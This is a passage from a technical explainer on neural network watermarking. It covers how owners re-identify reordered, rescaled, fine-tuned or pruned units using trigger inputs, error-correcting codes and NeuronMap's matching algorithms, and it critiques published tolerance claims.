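An owner who uses ordinary photographs as triggers doesn't choose the codes. Some units may then receive the same code by chance. To estimate how often, suppose that each unit is active with probability $p$ on each trigger, independently of the other units and triggers. Two units agree on a trigger if both are active, which has probability $p^2$, or both are inactive, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. They have the same code if they agree on all $T$ triggers. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of units, so the expected number of pairs with the same code is

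$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\left(p^2+(1-p)^2\right)^T$$

The chance that any collision occurs can't exceed this number. Rényi proved the inequality in his 1965 paper for tests on which every pair of elements agrees equally often. He also treated several response levels, for which the sum of the squared probabilities of the levels replaces the expression in brackets. With four equally likely levels, the chance that two units agree on a trigger is 1/4.

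For 128 units there are 8,128 pairs. The table shows how many on/off triggers are needed to keep the expected number of collisions below 0.01, and the minimum when the owner can choose the codes.

| Share of units active on each trigger | Chosen codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 7 | 20 |
| One quarter | 10 | 29 |
| About one tenth | 19 | 69 |

Units that are rarely active take more triggers to tell apart, because a trigger can't distinguish two units that are both inactive. At $p$ = 0.1, two units agree on 82% of triggers, nearly always because both are inactive.

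The minimum of seven triggers almost never works if the codes are random. Seven random triggers at $p$ = 0.5 leave an expected 63.5 colliding pairs, and by Rényi's exact formula the chance of no collision is about 1 in $10^{54}$. Fourteen random triggers raise that chance to 61%. Rényi found it surprising that random selection needs only about twice as many subsets as the best design. It needs about twice as many because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of units. An owner looking for one particular unit has only 127 possible collisions to avoid, so 14 triggers give that unit a code of its own with more than 99% probability.

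### Why correlated units need more triggers

Units in a trained network aren't independent. Two units that detect similar features tend to be active on the same photographs, so they agree more often than the formula assumes. If a pair agrees on a fraction $a$ of inputs, its chance of collision after $T$ triggers is $a^T$. For $a = 0.95$, the chance is still 36% after 20 triggers. Bringing it below 1% takes 90 triggers, or 459 if $a = 0.99$.

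The expected number of collisions is the sum of $a^T$ over all pairs, where $a$ is a pair's rate of agreement. As $T$ grows, the most similar pairs contribute most of this sum, even if the average rate of agreement is low. An owner should therefore measure how often the closest pairs agree instead of estimating $p$ for the whole layer.

It helps if the owner selects the photographs from a large pool, repeatedly adding one that splits a group of units with the same code. Each addition creates at least one new group, so the process ends after at most $N-1$ photographs, provided that the whole pool separates the units.

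### Correcting misread responses

Different codes are enough to tell units apart only if every response keeps its level. Fine-tuning, pruning and rounding can change levels, so the codes should also be far apart. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ. The codes 101 and 100 have a Hamming distance of 1.

The owner can then give each unit in the suspect model the label whose code is nearest to the unit's reading, a method called nearest-code decoding. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between any two codes. A reading with $e$ errors is at distance $e$ from the correct code and at least $d-e$ from every other code, so the correct code is always the nearest if $e$ is less than $d/2$.

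The eight-unit example can tolerate one error if the owner adds three check triggers. Trigger 4 should activate a unit if exactly one of triggers 1 and 2 does. Trigger 5 should do the same for triggers 1 and 3, and trigger 6 for triggers 2 and 3. Any two of the resulting codes differ in at least three positions. Unit 5 now has the code 101101, and misreading its third response gives 100101. The table compares this reading with all eight codes.

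| Unit | Code | Distance from 100101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000 | 3 |
| 1 | 001011 | 4 |
| 2 | 010101 | 2 |
| 3 | 011110 | 5 |
| 4 | 100110 | 2 |
| 5 | 101101 | 1 |
| 6 | 110011 | 3 |
| 7 | 111000 | 4 |

Unit 5's code is the nearest, so the owner labels the unit correctly despite the error. Adding triggers doesn't always protect against such errors. With one trigger per unit and responses read as on or off, any two codes differ in exactly two positions, however many units there are. If a unit fails to respond to its own trigger, its reading is all zeros, which is equally far from every code.

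### The claim of 40% tolerance

In *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) applied error-correcting codes to the units of a watermarked layer. They used 160 triggers and two response levels on layers of 64 and 128 channels in two residual networks. By their calculation, the codes can correct up to 65 misread positions for 64 units and up to 64 for 128 units. They conclude that decoding would still be unique with up to 40% of the positions misread.

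The calculation is a form of the sphere-packing bound. Around each code, imagine a ball that contains every reading with at most $e$ errors. If the balls don't overlap, each reading in them leads back to one code. The balls must all fit among the $2^T$ possible readings, so for two levels

$$N\sum_{t=1}^{e}\binom{T}{t}\le 2^T$$

The usual version of the inequality starts the sum at zero to include the reading without errors, but this makes no practical difference here. With $N$ = 128 and $T$ = 160, the largest $e$ that satisfies the inequality is 64. But the inequality compares only total volumes, so satisfying it doesn't show that the balls can fit without overlapping. Li, Wang and Zhu introduce it as a necessary condition, but then use its largest solution as the number of errors that the code can correct.

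A different count, which is new and unpublished, shows that this number is impossible. Correcting 64 errors with certainty requires any two codes to differ in at least 129 of the 160 positions, and even three codes can't meet that requirement. With only two levels, at least two of the three codes agree in each position, so at most two of the three pairs differ there. The differences across all three pairs therefore add up to at most 320, so at least one pair differs in 106 positions or fewer.

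Applying the same argument to all the codes gives the Plotkin bound. If $z$ of the 128 codes have a zero in a given position, then $z(128-z)$ pairs differ there. This is largest when $z$ is 64, where 4,096 of the 8,128 pairs differ. The average distance over 160 positions is therefore at most 160 × 4,096 / 8,128, or about 80.6, and the smallest distance, which is a whole number, can't exceed 80.

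The limit is also 80 for 64 units. The average distance is about 81.3, which does not by itself rule out a smallest distance of 81. But suppose each code gets one more position, chosen so that every code has an even number of ones. All distances are then even, so a smallest distance of 81 would become at least 82. This is impossible, because the average over 161 positions is at most 81.8 and the smallest distance cannot exceed the average.

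If any two codes differ in at least 80 of the 160 positions, nearest-code decoding is certain to correct up to 39 errors, or 24% of the positions. Forty errors can leave a reading equally close to two codes. The rows of a Hadamard matrix of order 160 (a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their places) provide enough codes at this distance. Among 128 codes drawn at random, the closest pair typically differs in about 57 positions, so decoding is certain to correct only 28 errors, or about 17%.

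### Random errors

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which the errors fall exactly where two codes differ. Random errors are usually spread over many positions and do less harm. Rényi (1961), in *Egy információelméleti problémáról* ("On a problem of information theory"), analysed this case. One of his examples is a mechanic who looks for a faulty part by testing subsystems of a machine with an unreliable meter. Each answer is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others, and the searcher picks the element that agrees with the most answers. This is nearest-code decoding with random codes. For large $n$, the number of tests needed is about

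$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1-h(q)}$$

where $h$ is the binary entropy from Katona's bound. An unreliable answer is worth only $1-h(q)$ bits. For 128 units, the formula gives about 37 triggers if 25% of the responses are misread and about 241 if 40% are. By this estimate, 160 triggers are ample at 25% and too few at 40%.

The formula gives only the leading term, so it doesn't show how many units the owner would get right. Rényi also gave an exact expression for the probability that the correct element has more agreements than any other. Applied to 128 random codes of 160 positions, with each position misread independently, it gives the following estimates:

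- At an error rate of 25%, nearest-code decoding mislabels about one unit in 5,000. The whole layer comes out right about 98% of the time.
- At 40%, it identifies only about 45% of the units, or some 58 out of 128. Raising this to 99% would take roughly 650 triggers.

The claim of 40% tolerance therefore fails for random errors as well as worst-case ones, although 160 triggers can withstand a substantial error rate. Nearest-code decoding labels each unit separately, so an owner could improve on 45% by also requiring that no two units receive the same label.

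Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic. If fine-tuning lowers a unit's bias, its responses to many triggers fall together, and several of its ones may turn into zeros at once. An average error rate of 25% could then come from many units with almost no errors and a few with far more than 39. Adding triggers reduces the effect of independent errors, but it doesn't help identify a unit that has become inactive on nearly every input.

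## Building triggers that produce a chosen code

An owner who chooses the codes in advance needs trigger inputs that make the units produce them. Li, Wang and Zhu search for these triggers by gradient descent on the input. The method resembles activation maximization, but each trigger has to bring every unit in the layer to a prescribed level at once. They posted the scheme in December 2021 and presented it in 2022 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. Generating the triggers doesn't change the reference model, so it can't reduce the network's accuracy. The owner can also generate many triggers in parallel.

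### Choosing the levels and the codes

The owner first runs the reference model on training data and collects the responses of all the units in the layer. A clustering algorithm sorts them into $K$ groups of similar values, and the centre of each group becomes one of the response levels. For example, the responses 0, 0, 0, 0, 2.3 and 2.7 form two groups, with centres 0 and 2.5.

The levels come from real responses, so the layer can probably reach them. But all units share the same centres, and some may respond more weakly than others. A unit that never exceeds 0.8 on the training data may still have a target of 2.5 on many triggers.

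The owner then gives each unit a code, which specifies a level for each of the $T$ triggers. Li, Wang and Zhu use an error-correcting code so that a few misread responses don't cause one unit to be mistaken for another. As the previous section showed, the codes tolerate fewer errors than the paper claims.

The way the owner assigns the codes affects how much the extra triggers help. In their follow-up paper on NeuronMap, Li, Wang and Liew give a formula that numbers the units in base $K$ and uses one digit for each trigger. With two levels and 128 units, only the first seven digits differ between units. If the owner has 100 triggers, all the units have the same target on the other 93, so those triggers add nothing to the distance between codes.

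### Optimising the triggers

Let $m_0, \dots, m_{K-1}$ be the centres, and let $c_i(t)$ be the number of the level that unit $i$ should show on trigger $t$. The first kind of trigger minimises the total squared distance between the responses and their targets:

$$L_1(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i(x_t)-m_{c_i(t)}\right)^2$$

A program minimises this loss separately for each trigger.

The loss doesn't exactly match what the owner needs. If a unit's target is 2.5, a response of 5 adds as much to the loss as a response of 0, although the owner would read the 5 correctly and the 0 incorrectly. The program may therefore lower large responses that are already good enough.

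The second kind of trigger also has to work on altered networks. The owner makes fine-tuned and pruned copies of the reference model and optimises each trigger over the original and the copies together. If every network has equal weight, the loss is

$$L_2(x_t)=\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{M}(x_t)-m_{c_i(t)}\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ contains the reference model and its copies, and $r_i^{M}$ is the response of unit $i$ in network $M$. The owner made the copies without shuffling them, so the position of each unit is known. A trigger that depends on a fragile detail of the original network will have a high loss on the copies, and the program will move away from it. The owner doesn't know how an attacker will fine-tune or prune the network, however, so the benefit depends on how closely the copies resemble the attacker's version.

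### Reading the suspect model

The owner feeds the triggers to the suspect model and rounds each response to the nearest centre. For the unit at position $j$, this gives the reading

$$\hat c_j(t)=\arg\min_k\left|r_j(x_t)-m_k\right|$$

The owner then labels the unit by nearest-code decoding. Once every unit has a label, the owner can put the layer back in its original order and run the watermark verifier as usual.

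### An example with four units

This network has two inputs and one layer of four ReLU units without biases. The centres are 0 and 2.5, shown in the table as 0 and 1. The six triggers are in the column headings.

| Unit | Weights | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, −2.5) | (2.5, 0) | (0, 2.5) | (−2.5, 0) | (0, −2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
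| 3 | −1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any two codes differ in at least three positions, so the owner can correct one misread response per unit. All six triggers produce their target responses exactly. To find the first trigger, the program might start from (0.5, 1), where the responses are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The targets are 2.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, so the loss is 2² + 1.5² = 6.25. The gradient is (−4, −3), and a step of size 0.25 moves the input to (1.5, 1.75), where the loss is about 1.56. Each further step halves the remaining distance to (2.5, 2.5).

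Starting from (−1, 1) doesn't work. Unit 1 is inactive there, so its response has no gradient, while unit 3 is active and should be off. The program raises the first input towards zero to turn off unit 3 but never makes that input positive. Unit 1 therefore stays off, the loss never falls below 6.25, and the owner has to try another starting point.

Some codes are impossible in this network from any starting point. Units 1 and 3 have opposite weights, so no input activates both, and the same is true of units 2 and 4. If the owner could choose any codes, five triggers would be enough to keep four codes at least three positions apart, but with these restrictions the owner needs six.

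Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a copy and then shuffles its units. The owner sees only the units' positions in the file. Responses above 1.25, the midpoint between the centres, count as 1.

| Position | Weights | Responses to the six triggers | Reading | Nearest code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.1, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 2.75, 0 | 000010 | Unit 3 |
| Second | 0.8, −0.4 | 1, 3, 2, 0, 0, 1 | 011000 | Unit 1 |
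| Third | 0, −1.2 | 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 010001 | Unit 4 |
| Fourth | 0.1, 0.9 | 2.5, 0, 0.25, 2.25, 0, 0 | 100100 | Unit 2 |

Fine-tuning has lowered unit 1's response to the first trigger from 2.5 to 1, which causes an error in the second position. The reading, 011000, differs from unit 1's code in one position and from the codes of units 2, 3 and 4 in four, three and two positions, so the owner still labels the unit correctly.

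### How many units the triggers identified

Li, Wang and Zhu tested their 160-trigger codes on the 64-unit and 128-unit layers of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with response levels of 0 and 2.5. They used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR (small colour photographs).

There were more triggers than units in either layer, so the codes tolerated errors but did not require fewer triggers than using one per unit. In larger layers, the codes could still reduce the number of triggers needed.

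The researchers measured alignment accuracy, the share of units that received the correct label, on the 128-unit layer. After reordering, triggers optimised on the reference model alone identified 98.4% of the units, and those also optimised on the altered copies identified 97.2%. The second kind of trigger may fit the original slightly less well because it has to work on several networks, which could explain the small difference.

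Li, Wang and Zhu also tried training images, random noise and images from outside the training data. With these, they identified between 1.0% and 2.3% of the units, or one to three out of 128. Random guessing would identify one unit correctly on average.

### Why ordinary inputs scored near chance

The low scores are puzzling because reordering alone doesn't change any unit's response. An owner who recorded the responses to 160 photographs could therefore find each unit again by looking for the same numbers, unless two units responded identically to every photograph.

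The probable explanation is that the experiment compared the readings with codes that the owner had assigned beforehand. The optimised triggers produce those codes because the program adjusted them to do so. An ordinary photograph produces a pattern unrelated to the assigned codes, so the nearest code is correct only by luck. In the four-unit example, if the owner replaced all six triggers with photographs and unit 1 gave the reading 000110, the nearest code would be unit 3's, even if no other unit gave the same reading.

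The owner may instead have recorded new codes from the photographs, with rounding to two levels making most of them identical. To lower the score to 2%, however, rounding would have to give nearly all the units the same code across 160 images. This is unlikely for training images, because the centre at 2.5 came from responses to such images, and some of those responses must have been high. It is more plausible for noise, which may excite few units strongly.

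Later evidence supports the first explanation. Li, Wang and Liew compared the suspect model's responses with recorded ones. When the attacker had only reordered and rescaled the units, this comparison recovered their order perfectly with both training images and random inputs.

The 2021 comparison therefore shows that an owner who assigns codes in advance must optimise the triggers to match them, but not that optimised triggers distinguish units better than photographs do. Assigning codes in advance lets the owner choose how far apart they are, but it saves very little space. A table of recorded two-level codes for 128 units and 160 triggers takes only 20,480 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, less than one 32 × 32 colour image.

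### Restoring the watermarks

Identifying the units helps an owner only if the watermark verifier works again afterwards. Li, Wang and Zhu tested whether it does with four schemes, placing each mark in both layers. Uchida's scheme reads a message from the averaged weights. Fan's scheme uses secret "passports", and the Residual scheme extracts the mark from residuals of the weights. MTLSign adds a separate classifier, which reads the mark from the units' responses to secret inputs.

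The researchers attacked the marked layers by reordering the units, by fine-tuning the network and reordering its units, and by pruning units and reordering the rest. They measured the share of 1,000 trials in which each verifier gave the correct result. Without alignment, all three attacks reduced this share to 0.0% for every scheme. The next table shows the share after alignment on ResNet-18, averaged over the three datasets. The first number in each cell is for triggers optimised on the reference model alone, and the second is for triggers optimised over the altered copies too.

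| Watermark | Reordering only (%) | Fine-tuning and reordering (%) | Pruning and reordering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 95.7 / 95.5 | 69.4 / 90.3 | 54.4 / 74.3 |
| Fan | 95.1 / 95.1 | 74.3 / 75.2 | 67.9 / 76.5 |
| Residual | 98.3 / 98.0 | 82.7 / 87.4 | 77.7 / 82.6 |
| MTLSign | 99.1 / 98.6 | 79.9 / 87.9 | 75.4 / 83.9 |

The two kinds of trigger performed almost equally well when the attacker had only reordered the network's units. When the attacker had also changed the network, the altered copies raised average verification across the four schemes from about 77% to 85% after fine-tuning and from about 69% to 79% after pruning. Uchida's scheme gained about 20 percentage points in both cases, while Fan's gained less than one point after fine-tuning.

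Verification can fail because the triggers labelled some units wrongly, or because fine-tuning or pruning damaged the mark itself, which even a perfect alignment would not repair. The table doesn't separate these causes, so its figures don't measure the share of units correctly identified. The gains from the second kind of trigger are easier to interpret because changing the triggers affects only the alignment. The 21-point gain for Uchida's scheme after fine-tuning therefore suggests that poor alignment caused most of the failures with the first kind.

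Even with the better triggers, Uchida's scheme failed in about a quarter of the trials after pruning. If an attacker removes a unit, no trigger can recover its code from the suspect model. The owner can still align the remaining units, but loses any part of the mark that depended on the missing one.

Reordering is still a problem for marks that the owner reads directly from the weights, and it is the main attack that Yakushev, Abud and colleagues (2026) aim to counter.

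### Units that never respond

Li, Wang and Zhu found that about 2% of the units always output zero. A ReLU unit does this if the sum entering it can never be positive. For example, a unit with incoming weights −1 and −2 and a bias of −1 outputs zero whenever both inputs are zero or positive. Such a unit outputs zero for every trigger, so its reading is all zeros whatever code the owner assigned to it.

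These units may account for most of the errors that remained after reordering alone. In a layer of 128 units, 2% is two or three units, and an accuracy of 98.4% means two wrong labels. The triggers optimised on the reference model may therefore have identified nearly every unit that could be identified.

If a layer contains only one such unit, the owner can reserve the all-zero code for it and recognise it as the only unit that never responds. If there are several, the owner can't tell them apart by their responses. With two or three, the owner could run the watermark verifier on every possible order (two or six, respectively), although each extra attempt gives an unrelated network another chance to pass. If 2% of the units in a 1,024-unit layer were like this, there would be about 20 of them, with more than $10^{18}$ possible orders.

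Confusing these units doesn't change what the network computes, since they contribute nothing to the next layer, and it doesn't harm a watermark based on their responses. A watermark in the weights is more vulnerable, because two units that both output zero can have quite different weights. An attacker can also overwrite those weights without affecting the network, as long as the units still output zero. The ResNet-18 results don't show how much this mattered in practice. After reordering, MTLSign, which uses responses, had the highest recovery rate, but Residual, which uses weights, did almost as well.

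### Rescaled units

None of the three attacks in the 2021 experiments rescaled the units. With centres at 0 and 2.5, multiplying a unit's responses by less than one half moves a response of 2.5 below the midpoint, so the owner reads it as zero. In the four-unit example, multiplying unit 1 by 0.4 turns its three responses of 2.5 into 1. Its reading becomes 000000, which is closest to the code of unit 3. An attacker who multiplied every unit in a layer by a small enough factor would make all the readings zero.

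Large factors do less damage. A response of exactly zero stays zero, and a response of 2.5 moves further above the midpoint. But the optimisation may leave a unit at 0.2 where the target is zero, and a factor of 7 would raise that to 1.4, which the owner would read as a 1.

As with one trigger per unit, the owner can divide each unit's responses by the highest one and place the midpoint at one half. This works in the reordered example, but a single unusually high response can cause errors. If fine-tuning raised one of a unit's responses to 6 and left the others at 2.5, the others would become 0.42 after the division and count as zeros. De Sousa Trias and colleagues instead propose comparing the length of each unit's weight vector with that of the matching original, which reveals any rescaling and lets the owner correct it. The owner would first need to match the units using a method that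 rescaling doesn't affect.

### Deeper layers

The layers of 64 and 128 units come early in the networks. ResNet-18's last layers have 512 channels each, so a trigger there would have to bring 512 responses close to their targets at once. The effects of fine-tuning in the earlier layers may also add up. But in deeper layers, a channel's value at one fixed pixel depends on a larger part of the image, so the program has more pixels to adjust. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is stronger.

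Li, Wang and Liew later generated triggers of this kind for deeper and larger layers, including the 76th convolutional layer of ResNet-101, which has 1,024 units. The triggers recovered the units' order perfectly after reordering and rescaling. Optimised triggers can therefore work in deep layers, but this result doesn't test the 2021 decoding, because the researchers compared the responses directly without rounding them to codes. They also found that generating the triggers took a prohibitive amount of computation for complex networks and large numbers of triggers.

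## Matching units by their full response vectors

Rounding a response to one of two levels discards most of the information in it. If the cutoff is 1.25, a unit that responds to three triggers with 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 has the same code as one that responds with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. NeuronMap, the defence Li, Wang and Liew developed against their own reordering and rescaling attack, keeps the responses as real numbers. The owner stores a row of responses for each unit of the reference model, feeds the same triggers to the suspect model, and matches each suspect row to the reference row it most resembles.

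### What the attack does to the response matrix

Let $Y$ be the reference model's response matrix. If an attacker applies the matrix $\phi$ to the layer, the suspect model's response matrix is $Y^\phi=\phi Y$. In an example with three units and three triggers, the owner sees these two matrices:

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\phi=\begin{pmatrix}0&6&2\\0.5&0.5&0\\6&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

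The first suspect row is twice the second reference row, the second is half the third, and the third is three times the first. The unknown matrix is therefore

$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&0&0.5\\3&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The triggers enter at the network's input, so reordering or rescaling the units of earlier layers doesn't change these rows. If a watermark depends on responses, the owner only has to match the units of the marked layers. Matching takes twice as long for a watermark in the weights, such as Uchida's, because the watermark also depends on the order of the previous layer's units.

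Keeping the exact values also changes how many triggers the owner needs. The bound $K^T\ge N$ from the counting argument doesn't apply to unrounded responses, because it assumes a fixed number $K$ of distinguishable levels. One trigger is still too few, because an attacker can rescale an active unit to give any positive response to that trigger. Two can be enough, because rescaling doesn't change the ratio between a unit's two responses.

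Matching ReLU units requires more triggers because many of their responses are zero. Two units that respond only to the same trigger have proportional response vectors, so a comparison that ignores scale can't distinguish them. If each unit has an independent 50% chance of responding to each trigger, about 1% of units respond to at most one of 10 triggers, and about 0.002% respond to at most one of 20.

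### Why solving for φ directly fails

If there are as many triggers as units and $Y$ has an inverse, the owner can calculate $\phi=Y^\phi Y^{-1}$. With more triggers than units, the pseudo-inverse gives the matrix that fits the responses with the smallest total squared error:

$$\hat\phi=Y^\phi Y^{\mathsf T}(YY^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

In the example, this returns $\phi$ exactly. But suppose the attacker also fine-tuned the network, changing the last response in the first suspect row from 2 to 1.5. The first row of the estimate then changes from (0, 2, 0) to (−0.3, 1.8, 0.6), which would make the suspect unit a mixture of all three reference units, one with a negative weight. Reordering and positive rescaling can't produce such a row, so the owner can't undo the attack by inverting the estimate.

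Keeping only the largest entry in the row would give the right answer here. It is less reliable when two reference units have nearly proportional responses, because the inverse then contains large numbers that magnify small errors.

The formula also requires at least as many triggers as units. Li and colleagues used at most 100 triggers, and only two of the 12 layers in their experiments had 100 units or fewer.

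### The greedy algorithm

NeuronMap uses a procedure named GreedyPhi, which builds an estimate with one nonzero entry in each row and column. It works as follows:

1. If the suspect layer has fewer units than the reference layer, the program adds rows of zeros to $Y^\phi$ to make up the difference.
2. It sets $\hat\phi$ to the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place.
3. It takes the first suspect row, $s$. For each reference row $r$ that is still free, it calculates the factor that brings $r$ as close as possible to $s$, which is $\beta=(s\cdot r)/(r\cdot r)$.
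4. It calculates the squared distance that remains, $d=\lVert s-\beta r\rVert^2$.
5. It chooses the free reference row with the smallest $d$. In a tie, it takes the later row.
6. It swaps that row into the same position as $s$, multiplies it by its $\beta$, and applies the same change to $\hat\phi$.
7. It moves on to the next suspect row and repeats steps 3 to 6 with the reference rows that are left.

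The table shows the calculation for the example. Each cell gives $\beta$ followed by $d$.

| Suspect row | Reference unit 1: (2, 0, 1) | Reference unit 2: (0, 3, 1) | Reference unit 3: (1, 1, 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6, 2) | 0.4; 39.2 | 2; 0 | 3; 22 | Unit 2, factor 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.2; 0.3 | already matched | 0.5; 0 | Unit 3, factor 0.5 |
| (6, 0, 3) | 3; 0 | already matched | already matched | Unit 1, factor 3 |

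These choices give exactly the $\phi$ above. The owner then moves the third suspect unit to first place and divides its responses by 3, and reorders and rescales the other two units using their own positions and factors. The original watermark verifier can now read the layer.

Substituting the formula for $\beta$ into $d$ gives

$$d=\lVert s\rVert^2\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two rows. The length of $s$ is the same for every candidate, so the program is choosing the reference row whose direction is closest to that of $s$. Rescaling changes a row's length but not its direction, so it can't affect the choice.

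Units that never respond need special treatment, which the printed algorithm doesn't include. If a reference row is all zeros, the formula for $\beta$ divides by zero. If a suspect row is all zeros, every active reference row fits it equally well with $\beta=0$, and the resulting $\hat\phi$ has no inverse. The same happens with the rows of zeros that the program adds in step 1.

### Greedy and optimal matching

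GreedyPhi never revises a choice, so one mistake can cause another. Suppose that fine-tuning has changed unit 3's responses from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0.2, 0.2), and that this unit comes first in the suspect file. Units 1 and 2 follow it, unchanged. The remaining distances $d$ are:

| Suspect row | Reference unit 1 | Reference unit 2 | Reference unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.112 | 1.016 | 0.36 |
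| (2, 0, 1) | 0 | 4.9 | 3 |
| (0, 3, 1) | 9.8 | 0 | 5.5 |

The first suspect row is slightly closer to reference unit 1 than to reference unit 3, so GreedyPhi matches it to unit 1. The second row fits unit 1 perfectly, but unit 1 is already taken, so GreedyPhi has to match the row to unit 3. Two of the three labels are wrong, and the distances add up to 3.112, compared with 0.36 for the correct matching. GreedyPhi would have found the correct matching if the second row had come first in the file.

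Finding the one-to-one matching with the smallest total is called the assignment problem. The classical solution is the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. Every complete matching uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so subtracting the same number from a whole row or column lowers every total equally and doesn't change which matching has the smallest total. The algorithm uses such subtractions to create zeros, then looks for a set of zeros with one in each row and column.

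In the table, subtracting 0.112 from the first row leaves 0, 0.904 and 0.248. The third column now contains 0.248, 3 and 5.5, and subtracting 0.248 from it creates a zero where the first row meets reference unit 3. The three rows can now be matched at zeros to units 3, 1 and 2, which is the correct matching. The subtracted numbers add up to 0.36, the total distance of this matching. Larger tables usually need more rounds of subtraction.

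The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of units, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* notes. The largest layer that Li and colleagues tested has 3,072 units, and 3,072 cubed is about 29 billion. GreedyPhi needs roughly half a billion multiplications to compare the rows of that layer over 100 triggers. The difference is unlikely to matter for a check that an owner runs once per suspect model. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) points to a ready-made solver in SciPy, a standard Python library. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), a paper on merging separately trained networks, also matches units by their responses by solving an assignment problem, one layer at a time.

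However, if the owner applies the Hungarian algorithm to NeuronMap's distances, an attacker can change the matching by rescaling units. The distances in each row of the table are proportional to the squared length of the suspect row, so rescaling a unit changes its influence on the total. If the attacker multiplies the first suspect unit by 10, its distances become 11.2, 101.6 and 36. The correct matching then has a total of 36, while the wrong one from GreedyPhi has a total of 14.2 and becomes the optimum. The owner can prevent this by dividing each row of the table by the squared length of its suspect row, which leaves $1-\cos^2\theta$ in every cell.

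Another greedy rule starts with the smallest distance in the whole table instead of working through the rows in file order. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) uses it to compare weights. It gives the right answer in the example above, but it isn't always optimal either. If one suspect unit has distances of 1 and 2 and another has distances of 2 and 10, the rule takes the 1 and then has to take the 10, for a total of 11, while the other matching has a total of 4. *Similarity-Guided Optimization Strategies for Approximate Network Symmetry Detection* (2026) runs both a row-by-row greedy rule and the Hungarian algorithm and keeps the candidate with the best score.

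Li and colleagues don't compare GreedyPhi with optimal matching. Their results suggest that greedy matching was usually good enough for verifying a watermark.

### How well NeuronMap restored the watermarks

The experiments used the same six networks and five verifiers as the attack. The researchers tried 10, 20, 50 and 100 triggers of three kinds: training examples, random inputs, and optimised triggers like those of the 2021 scheme. When the attack used only reordering and rescaling, NeuronMap restored the AUC to 1.00 in every case. Aligning the independent networks in the same way didn't make the verifiers wrongly accept more of them.

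This was the easy case because, without retraining, the correct reference row fits perfectly. In a harder test, the attacker first fine-tuned the network, or pruned and retrained it, and then reordered and rescaled the units of both marked layers. The table gives the highest AUC any verifier reached without NeuronMap and the lowest any verifier reached with it.

| Network | Units in the marked layers | Highest AUC without NeuronMap | Lowest AUC with NeuronMap, fine-tuned | Lowest AUC with NeuronMap, pruned and retrained |
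|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 328 and 75 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| LeNet | 16 and 120 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-34 | 128 and 256 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Transformer | 200 and 200 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-101 | 512 and 1,024 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 768 and 3,072 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Most of the remaining loss came from pruning and fine-tuning rather than poor alignment. Li and colleagues also tested the original verifiers on networks that the attacker had fine-tuned or pruned but whose units were still in order. When the attacker also reordered and rescaled the units and the owner then ran NeuronMap, the AUC was the same in 56 of 60 results and never fell by more than 0.02 in the other four.

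The AUC can stay at 1.00 even if NeuronMap mislabels some units, but the verification losses are more sensitive to these errors. For ResNet-34, the share of wrong bits in Uchida's message rose by 3.7 percentage points with fine-tuning alone and by 4.0 points with the attack and NeuronMap added. Li and colleagues don't report the share of units matched correctly, so it is unknown how many units NeuronMap mislabeled.

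In some cases the loss was lower after the attack followed by NeuronMap than after fine-tuning alone. On LeNet, the increase in the distance between responses was about 60% smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can amplify a unit's output and mislead the verifier. NeuronMap divides each unit by its estimated factor, which removes that amplification along with the attacker's.

NeuronMap can also produce false matches between heavily pruned networks, because sparse weight matrices are easier to make alike by reordering and rescaling.

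### Random inputs and optimised triggers

When the attacker had fine-tuned or pruned the network, optimised triggers consistently gave worse results than training examples or random inputs. Generating them also usually took longer than running GreedyPhi, while the other two kinds took negligible time. Using more triggers generally lowered the verification loss, so Li and colleagues recommend using many random inputs. With random inputs, the owner also doesn't have to disclose training data to a judge.

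In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, random inputs and training images scored near chance. The paper says that for ordinary inputs, Li, Wang and Zhu took each unit's code from its own rounded responses. This contradicts the previous section, which attributed the low scores to codes that the owner had fixed in advance. The scores would then mean that rounding gave nearly all the units the same code, which is hard to believe for training images, because their responses formed two groups with centres 2.4 apart. The low scores remain unexplained, and the 2023 results are better evidence of how well ordinary inputs can identify units.

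Li, Wang and Liew think optimised triggers perform poorly because they require extreme responses. Each trigger must push some units very high and others very low, and retraining the network changes these responses more. In the autoencoder, 20 epochs of fine-tuning changed the responses to optimised triggers visibly more than the responses to the other inputs. The estimates of $\phi$ also contained more outliers. Extreme responses helped in the 2021 scheme because they kept most readings far from the cutoff, but NeuronMap has no cutoff and so doesn't benefit from them.

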